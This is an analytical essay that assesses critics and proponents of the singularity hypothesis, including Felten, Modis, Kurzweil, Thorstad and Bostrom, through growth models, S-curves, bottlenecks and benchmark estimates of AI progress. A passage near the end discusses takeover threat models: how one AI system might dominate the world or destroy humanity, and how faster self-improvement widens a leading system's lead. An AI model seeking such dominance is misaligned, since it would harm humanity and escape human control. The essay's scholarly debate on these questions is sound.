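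Felten is closer to the truth about recent decades. The population's growth rate has fallen since about 1970, and Christiano agrees that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950 and that growth rates can't keep rising forever. The question for him is whether technology could still raise growth to 10% or 100% a year, finite rates that he thinks most people would count as a singularity.

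The mistake does less damage than it might, because Felten's main argument is about diminishing returns. He points out that computing power has grown about ten-billion-fold in fifty years without fundamentally changing human existence. In chess, exponential growth in computing power, along with similar growth in the performance of algorithms, produced only a steady linear rise in Elo ratings over more than thirty years. If designing machines is like playing chess, he suggests, the speed of improvement might be proportional to the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, I:

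dI/dt = k log I

Intelligence then grows roughly in proportion to T log T, where T is time, barely faster than linear growth. If k is 0.1 a year and I starts at 2, a hundredfold rise takes about 490 years, compared with 46 years for exponential growth with the same k. This argument is as strong against a hundredfold rise within a decade as it is against an infinite one. Felten finds such diminishing returns "very plausible" in machine design, but says that nobody can know for sure.

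Some readers objected that chess progress looks linear only because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Felten concedes in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one by changing the scale. He defends Elo as the natural choice because chess officials adopted it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation spaces its skill classes evenly, 200 points apart. Those are good reasons to rate players that way, but they don't establish how much a better designer speeds up the next design, which determines whether there is an explosion.

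Felten's next argument doesn't depend on the scale. Nobody can play better than perfectly, so chess ratings have a ceiling. A player who makes one mistake every two games against a perfect opponent plays as well as that opponent in half of them, so she scores at least 25% overall. That puts her at most about 200 points below perfect play. Research by the computer scientist Ken Regan suggested that perfect play would rate about 3600. Felten thought the best program might already be at 3500, and since ratings were rising by about 50 points a year, he expected them to level off within a few years. This argument puts a limit on finite growth, but only for a task with a best possible answer.

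In *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten turns to tasks such as image recognition, where performance is measured by an error rate. Suppose a machine's error rate halves every year. Half of its eventual advantage over people then comes in the first year after it overtakes them, and seven-eighths comes in the first three. On a chart covering many years, the benefit looks like a single step, which Felten thinks is far from an explosion. One of his readers replied that if machines suddenly passed people in most fields and people could never catch up, human life would change forever, which is how Felten had described the singularity in his first post. The reader has a point, because Vinge's version also requires only that superhuman minds arrive, not that they keep improving.

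### How high is the ceiling?

Modis argues that no natural process stays exponential. Growth looks exponential at first, but it depends on both how much has already grown and how much room is left, so it follows an S-curve, or logistic curve. Many other writers appeal to this principle. The blog post *The limits of technology* (2021) says transhumanists believe in "exponential growth towards infinity" and answers that natural systems follow the logistic curve. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) points out to AI investors that every growth plot eventually hits a limit.

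Critics can refute a literal infinity by showing that growth must eventually hit some limit, but to refute a very large and fast rise they also have to show that the limit is low.

Modis at least tries to do this. He calculates that an exponential curve lies 15% above the matching S-curve when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling. By the time anyone can easily tell the two apart, therefore, less than an eightfold rise remains. He then assumes that no process has a serious impact on society until it has reached about 10% of its ceiling, and compares it to a tree seedling, which rabbits can destroy until it reaches about a tenth of its final height. In his examples, such as American oil production, the impact begins at between 7% and 13%. If technology is already having an explosive effect, as Kurzweil believes, it can grow by a further factor of 14 at most. (In 2006 he had allowed a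 factor of almost 100.)

The seedling rule is doubtful, because a technology's effect on society depends on how people use it, not on how far it could eventually go. One of Becker's examples counts against the rule. By 1830, steam trains had matched the top speed of a horse, about 35 mph. The record for human travel reached 24,816 mph in 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon, and nobody has gone faster since. Becker uses this example to show, correctly, that exponential trends end. But 35 mph is only 0.14% of the final record, and 7% would be about 1,700 mph. Railways, cars and the first airliners came before anyone had travelled that fast, so Modis's rule implies that they came too early to matter much.

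Modis has not got reliable ceilings from fitting S-curves either. In 2006 he fitted one to the world's population in the twentieth century and got a ceiling of 9 billion people. In 2012 he fitted another to the population since the time of Christ and got 1.75 trillion by 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to reach 33% in ten years and then pause. By 2022 roughly two-thirds of the whole world was online.

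Modis did better at forecasting milestones. In 2006 he estimated that the next great milestone in human history would come between about 2008 and 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as that milestone and ranks it with the internet in importance. This is a success, though the range covered 25 years and he chose what counted as a milestone.

Kurzweil accused Modis of attacking a "straw man". He had explained in five sections of his book that each particular technology follows an S-curve. He argued that computing as a whole had kept growing exponentially because a new technology took over each time an old one reached its limits, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He also denied that every exponential goes on forever, but he thought the physics of computation left room for a further "trillions fold" improvement.

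The accusation is partly fair. Modis spends several pages on car accidents and deaths from AIDS, which have nothing to do with Kurzweil's forecasts, and he admits he got fed up with the book around page 150. But he acknowledges in both papers that Kurzweil accepts S-curves, and doesn't claim that Kurzweil predicts an infinity.

The real disagreement is over how much computing power will grow. Modis's figure is 14-fold and Kurzweil's is a trillionfold. If computing power doubles every year, the first rise takes less than four years and the second takes forty. Neither figure has much support. Modis's depends on the seedling rule, and Kurzweil's is only the most that physics would allow, which is no evidence that engineers will reach it.

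One of Modis's calculations also applies the ceiling too late. For the sake of argument, he lets Kurzweil's trend for supercomputers continue to 2045, when it reaches 6 × 10^23 operations a second, and only then limits further growth to a factor of less than 100. This would rule out the 10^50 that Kurzweil forecasts for later, but it leaves the trend intact up to 2045, the year of Kurzweil's singularity.

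Becker concentrates on the supply of new technologies, the part of Kurzweil's case that most needs defending. Nothing guarantees that the next technology will arrive on schedule. Kurzweil expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon chips around now, but they haven't. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer on Intel's board, told Becker that the number of transistors in a package was still growing exponentially but that the cost per transistor had recently gone up. The rising cost is the bigger worry for Kurzweil, because he measures computing power per dollar. Becker mentions infinity in connection with Kurzweil only when explaining the name "singularity", and his argument doesn't depend on it.

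### Critics who leave infinity out

Several recent critics don't discuss a literal infinity. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considers machines that quickly become "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than the average human. Marcus went through several definitions in 2026, none of them mathematical. In the University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter use Vinge's 1993 definition to test Sam Altman's claim that we are now in the singularity.

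The economist John Quiggin makes an argument that would work even against a claim of literal infinity. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) reposts his 2005 review of Kurzweil, which describes the singularity as an "almost instantaneous" change in what it means to be human. In a new introduction, Quiggin says that the outcome of the AI boom depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is how much more people buy when the price falls.

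If the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much computation each time the price halves, so their spending stays the same even if the amount a dollar buys goes to infinity. If the price fell a thousandfold, spending would rise about 32-fold with an elasticity of 1.5 and fall to about a thirty-second of its original level with an elasticity of 0.5. According to Quiggin, the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant.

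Quiggin thinks superintelligent agents, if they are developed, would make AI grow fast enough to take over the economy. Otherwise, he expects AI to transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. He currently finds the second outcome slightly more plausible, but says no one can be sure.

### Who is to blame for the confusion?

When Dvorsky said that no one was claiming an infinity, Naam answered that people should then stop using the word "Singularity". He complained that people mean very different things by it and that it gives the subject a quasi-religious air. People who worry about their health, climate change or poverty hear that the Singularity will take care of it. Dvorsky agreed that it was time to retire the term.

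Tyler makes a similar complaint, although he shares much of the proponents' optimism. He expects exponential growth to continue for a long time and bring "fantastic marvels", and says that "practically no futurists" support the idea of an infinity. But he thinks the word "singularity" strongly suggests either an infinity or a one-time event, and that it makes the futurists who use it look incompetent. He would rather go back to Good's term, "intelligence explosion".

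Tyler also doubts that progress will suddenly take off when machines pass human intelligence, because there is no single point at which they pass it. People vary in intelligence, machines are far ahead of us at some things and far behind at others, and they already do much of the work of designing other machines. This argument applies to any fast rise, finite or infinite.

The word "singularity" has misled people who aren't critics. The blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote AI 2027, wrote in his 2019 essay *1960* that Kurzweil expected some event to "catapult the economy to infinity". Kurzweil had denied this in the book Alexander was describing.

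Critics have some grounds for attacking a literal infinity, because proponents and modellers have kept publishing equations that reach one. Solomonoff, Moravec and Chalmers all did so, as do many of the 2026 models of AI research. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen calculates a date in 2034 at which a fitted curve becomes infinite, then explains that the infinity only marks where the model breaks. By Pedersen's own account, the only measure that follows such a curve is the number of research papers about emergence, which reflects human attention. The measures of what machines can do rise in straight lines. A reader who remembers only the title and the date could understandably be misled.

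A more serious charge is that proponents invoke an infinity for drama, then retreat to a more modest claim when challenged. To prove this, a critic would have to show the same person doing both. The charge fits Kurzweil and Chalmers poorly, because each rejects the infinity in the same work that uses it for effect. Yudkowsky gave up an infinity, but he did so openly and never went back, which looks more like a change of mind. Altman is easier to criticise because he invoked an event horizon in an essay about how gentle the singularity would be, although an event horizon isn't an infinity.

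Proponents can answer that critics should read the disclaimers. Vinge's have been public since 1998, but they appeared in an online discussion that most readers of his novels and essays probably never saw. Kurzweil's are in his books, so critics who attack him by name have no good reason to overlook them.

Dvorsky retreated during his debate with Naam, but not from a claim of infinity. He began "absolutely convinced" that machines would eventually exceed human abilities by an order of magnitude and that this would lead to an intelligence explosion. After Naam argued that more computing power often brings little progress, Dvorsky said he was "still on the fence" about a fast takeoff. He argued instead that an AI could do considerable damage without huge amounts of processing power. That may well be true, but it would not show that intelligence is about to explode.

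## How much evidence does the claim need once infinity is dropped?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the claim still needs a great deal of evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he addresses finite growth and argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect machines to become even a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people in a short time.

### The claim Thorstad attacks

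Thorstad's version of the hypothesis requires the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents to grow at an accelerating rate, and to keep growing until machines far more intelligent than people control human destiny. He takes the size of the increase from proponents. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set a minimum of 100 to 1,000 times the human level, and Chalmers compares the gap to the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human.

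"Accelerate" can mean two things. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 over equal intervals grows by a larger amount each time, but its percentage growth rate is constant. Exponential growth therefore accelerates only in absolute terms, while hyperbolic growth accelerates in both absolute and relative terms. Thorstad accepts either meaning, so he is attacking the claim that there will be prolonged exponential or hyperbolic growth over several orders of magnitude.

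The authors he discusses differ on this point. Good gave no growth law. Chalmers modelled the explosion as exponential. Bostrom's 2014 model is hyperbolic, and in it intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow from

dI/dt = k(1 + I)I

where I is the machine's intelligence, starting at 1. People supply a constant design effort of 1, the machine adds effort equal to its own intelligence, and k is set so that people alone would double I every 18 months. The thousandfold rise comes about 19 hours before the infinity, so Bostrom could give up the infinity and still be making almost the same forecast.

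Thorstad thinks exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion, but this is an objection to low growth rates, and exponential growth can have any rate. At 2% a year, a quantity takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubles every two years, it takes about 20.

### A heavy burden of proof

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By an "extraordinary" claim, he means one that has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence for it. He gives no number, but if a claim starts at 1%, for example, the evidence must be 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to bring the claim to even odds. If the claim starts at 20%, the evidence only has to be four times as likely.

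The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on the claim. A blow-up requires a growth law that holds at every size, which is about as strong as a growth claim can be. Acceleration over a limited range requires the law to hold only up to the top of that range. Fast growth at a constant rate may require only that a measured trend continue for a few more years, and its starting probability could be fairly high.

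This reason also overlaps with Thorstad's other four, which are obstacles to growth. Those obstacles are presumably a large part of why the claim is implausible to begin with, so using them again as evidence against it would be double-counting.

In a November 2022 working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend because it requires only that proponents have failed to make their case. He still writes there that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial, which is much stronger than saying it lacks support.

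### Four obstacles to growth

The first obstacle is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but by the end they needed eighteen times as much research to keep the same pace.

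The chip figures are less discouraging than they look. If capacity doubled every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period, and each took about 14% more research than the one before. At that rate, ten doublings would raise the difficulty almost fourfold. If each doubling of capacity also doubled the number of researchers, research effort would grow much faster than difficulty. That assumption is generous because it requires AI to do all the work. The estimates for AI software are also less favourable, and some include values at which progress slows down. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. Rising difficulty can defeat any of the three claims, but only if it rises faster than research effort.

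Bottlenecks are the next obstacle. If nine-tenths of the time a process takes can be eliminated and the remaining tenth cannot shrink at all, the process can become at most ten times as fast. Thorstad's examples of slow steps include mining materials and building chip factories. In one place he says that a single bottleneck is enough to "slow growth", but in his summary he says it would "halt an intelligence explosion". The arithmetic supports only the first statement. A step with a fixed minimum duration rules out a blow-up but still allows tenfold acceleration, and a claim of steady growth needs no acceleration at all.

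Thorstad also notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of a typical atom, that packing more of them together risks overheating, and that new chip factories cost billions. Any finite physical limit rules out an infinity. The other two claims depend equally on how high the limit is, because a thousandfold rise requires a limit at least a thousand times the starting level, whether the rise happens at a steady or an accelerating rate.

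The last obstacle is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing capacity. The number of transistors in the best chips went from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to that number, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. He also cites a 2022 survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

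This result is partly due to the choice of scale, because Elo ratings in chess and Go are logarithmic. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord makes this complaint about papers that contrast linear progress in chess with progress in other fields. Thorstad asked proponents for other measures that show consistent exponential increase, and said nobody had provided a plausible one. METR's time horizon is now a candidate because it has been doubling every few months, but it covers a fairly narrow range of tasks and nobody has shown that it is proportional to intelligence.

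| Reason for doubt | Against a finite-time blow-up | Against acceleration over a limited range | Against fast growth at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims need strong evidence | very strong | strong, especially for a long range | weaker if the trend already exists |
| Ideas get harder to find | works unless research effort outgrows difficulty for ever | works unless effort outgrows difficulty up to the top of the range | works unless effort keeps pace with difficulty |
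| Bottlenecks | decisive if any step has a minimum duration | limit the acceleration | weak, unless a necessary input stops growing |
| Physical constraints | decisive | depends on the height of the limit | depends on the height of the limit |
| Intelligence grows more slowly than capacity | weak, unless intelligence has a ceiling | strong | strong |

Unlike the other objections, the one in the last row gets stronger when infinity is dropped. If intelligence is only the logarithm of computing capacity, it still becomes infinite when capacity does. But if capacity merely grows a thousandfold, intelligence gains only about ten small steps, one for each doubling. Proponents who claim only a large finite rise therefore avoid most of the force of the bottleneck argument but are more exposed to this one.

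### Are Chalmers and Bostrom's arguments good enough?

Thorstad then asks whether the best philosophical arguments for the hypothesis can overcome these doubts. Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis was the gap between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about whether gains would continue over many generations of machines. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Intelligence is therefore different from design ability, and Chalmers's argument requires that more of the first produce more of the second.

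In Bostrom's more detailed argument, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. He gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. For example, an AI might read the whole Library of Congress, or a programmer might find the one missing insight. Thorstad finds the first plausible but thinks the gain would be too small to cause an explosion, since humanity already has the Library of Congress. He thinks the second only restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

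To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom also needs recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. He points out that this would follow if systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort rose eighteenfold and that capacity is not the same as intelligence.

The first of these corrections matters less than Thorstad suggests. The eighteenfold rise is in the effort per doubling, but recalcitrance is the effort per unit. A doubling in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell. With the corrected figure, growth in Bostrom's model is proportional to about I^1.8 instead of I² once the machine does most of the work, so the model still reaches infinity in finite time.

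The second correction is the important one. If intelligence rises by one unit each time capacity doubles, each unit takes about 14% more effort than the last. Growth in Bostrom's model would then be slower than exponential, as Thorstad says. The disagreement about Bostrom is therefore over how intelligence depends on capacity, which neither side has measured.

### A weaker hypothesis

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University, who wrote his reply with Tom Davidson, has defended the hypothesis by dividing it into a strong and a weak version. Syracuse University's announcement of a February 2026 lecture, *Rebooting the Singularity*, defines the hypothesis as a period of "rapid technological progress" once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This definition specifies no growth law and no number of orders of magnitude. Kirk-Giannini argues that the weak version has much better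 arguments behind it than the strong one and faces less compelling objections, yet is nearly as worrying for AI safety. The abstract of another talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but treats as credible the possibility that self-improvement could change AI capabilities in safety-relevant ways within a short time.

Kirk-Giannini also defends the strong version, using a mathematical model of when machine learning would sustain strong growth and evidence that it could. The model resembles the economic models of AI research, in which software supplies more researchers while new ideas get harder to find. By default, the model assumes that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency.

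Treating copies as extra researchers has some merit. A company that hires a thousand more engineers has to accept less talented ones, whereas a thousand copies of its best engineer would all be equally good. But the copies would also share the same blind spots, so a laboratory staffed entirely by them might keep making the same mistake. The assumption seems reasonable for the first few copies but doubtful for the millionth, which favours a claim about a limited range over one that has to hold indefinitely.

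In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad called the weak hypothesis "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion", without naming any paper. He said that people who put "weak" in front of the name were backpedalling, and that until very recently everyone had agreed that a singularity meant accelerating growth.

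Thorstad is right that this is a different claim, but Chalmers's 2012 definition already required a rapid increase rather than an accelerating one, and Kendiukhov was using the label "weak singularity" in 2020. Thorstad has a better case about the size of the increase, since Chalmers did require intelligence far above the human level. Thorstad's own definition has also shifted. His published paper had allowed exponential growth, but in the interview he said that accelerating growth typically means super-exponential growth, which he equated with hyperbolic growth and an infinity in finite time. Super-exponential growth need not reach infinity in finite time, and double exponential growth is an example that doesn't.

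A weaker claim needs less evidence, but it may also support fewer conclusions. Thorstad lists three extra tasks for people who fear a catastrophe from AI but don't rely on the singularity hypothesis. They have to explain how one system could dominate the world if its rivals have time to catch up. They have to show that a less powerful system could still destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. If the danger is further off, they also have to explain why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to better-informed successors.

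Even a modest acceleration would help with the first task. Ord notes that faster self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. Suppose software efficiency rises sixfold a year. A system with a three-month lead is then about 1.6 times as efficient as its rival. If research becomes ten times as fast, the same three-month lead makes it 88 times as efficient. This requires neither an infinity nor a rate that rises without limit, and it makes Kirk-Giannini's claim about the weak version plausible. It doesn't help with Thorstad's second task, because an 88-fold lead in efficiency may not be enough to do anything catastrophic.

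Thorstad also suspects that some people still rely on the strong hypothesis after they say they have dropped it. In the Into AI Safety interview, he gives the example of people who believe that humanity faces high risks this century but will be almost perfectly safe if it survives them. When he asks why the risk would fall so far, people tell him that AI will become smart enough, fast enough, to manage every other danger. He replies that such powers need an explanation, and that the explanation comes from the singularity hypothesis.

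### A thousandfold rise without any acceleration

A claim of a large finite rise can need surprisingly little evidence. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, so how long it takes depends on how fast the quantity already doubles.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives one estimate of how fast AI software is improving. It combines results from 38 tests and 179 AI models to give each model a single capability score. It then compares models trained in the same way with different amounts of computing, which shows how much the score rises when only the computing changes. It attributes any further rise over time to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the computing needed to train a model to a given score falls sixfold every year.

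At that rate, efficiency rises a thousandfold in about three years and ten months, with no acceleration. A second method, which follows the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, gives a ninefold gain each year, so a thousandfold gain takes just over three years. Chan and colleagues used a doubling time of 4.5 months in 2026, which is slightly more than a sixfold gain each year.

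The uncertainty is large, though. Ho and colleagues had suitable data on only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series, and their full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year. The thousandfold rise would take 21 months at the top of that range and would never happen at the bottom. These figures also assume a constant rate. Companies have been adding researchers and computing power throughout, and if ideas are getting harder to find, the rate would fall without those additions.

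A thousandfold gain in efficiency is also not a thousandfold gain in intelligence. By definition, a model that reaches a given score with a thousandth of the computing is as capable as the old one. To make a more capable model, the developers have to use the computing they save on a larger training run. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a thousand times as much effective computing adds about 1.16 points to the score, slightly more than the 1.05 points between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65). GPT-5 was a big improvement, but hardly anyone would say it was a thousand times as intelligent as GPT-4.

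It isn't clear what it would mean for machines to be "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than people on this scale. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of a test called WinoGrande, but the scores would fit the data equally well with zero anywhere else. Differences between scores are therefore meaningful but ratios are not, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Anyone who makes such a prediction needs a scale with a meaningful zero, and has to explain what a machine with a given score could do.

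METR's time horizon does have a meaningful zero. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in line with their capability score. By their formula, a gain of 1.16 points lengthens the tasks a system can handle about 70-fold. With the estimates from the separate Llama families, the increase would be between 20-fold and 160-fold. The same progress can therefore be described as a thousandfold gain in efficiency, a roughly 70-fold gain in time horizon or a 1.16-point gain in capability.

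### How large, how long and what stops it

Someone who predicts a singularity without a literal infinity still has to say what will rise and by how much. A prediction of a thousandfold gain in training efficiency could come true within four years without producing a capability gap anything like the one between a mouse and a human. Evidence for the efficiency gain would support a prediction of such a gap only if someone showed how capability depends on efficiency at levels no system has yet reached.

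The proponent also has to say how long the growth will last and whether it will accelerate. Past data can help with the second question. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace in their scores and found one in April 2024, when the most capable models' gains rose from 0.35 points a year to 0.69. This is evidence that progress can speed up, but a single increase between two steady rates does not show that the rate will keep rising. The method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulations that had none.

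Finally, something has to stop the rise, and where it stops determines what kind of machine exists afterwards. Ord lists several possible ceilings. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would lose some games that favour its opponent and couldn't predict every chaotic system. The available energy and matter, silicon chips, and neural networks as a method set lower limits. Growth might also stop because the training data contain too little about some subjects, or because the AI that began the process had some weakness.

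Ord observes that discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume it would end only at the highest of these ceilings, and so treat the resulting machine as all-knowing or perfectly rational. If the explosion ended because the training data ran out, the resulting system could be brilliant at mathematics but mediocre at anything people had never written down. Different explosions might also end at different levels, so anyone forecasting what such machines could do needs a reason to expect one ceiling rather than another.
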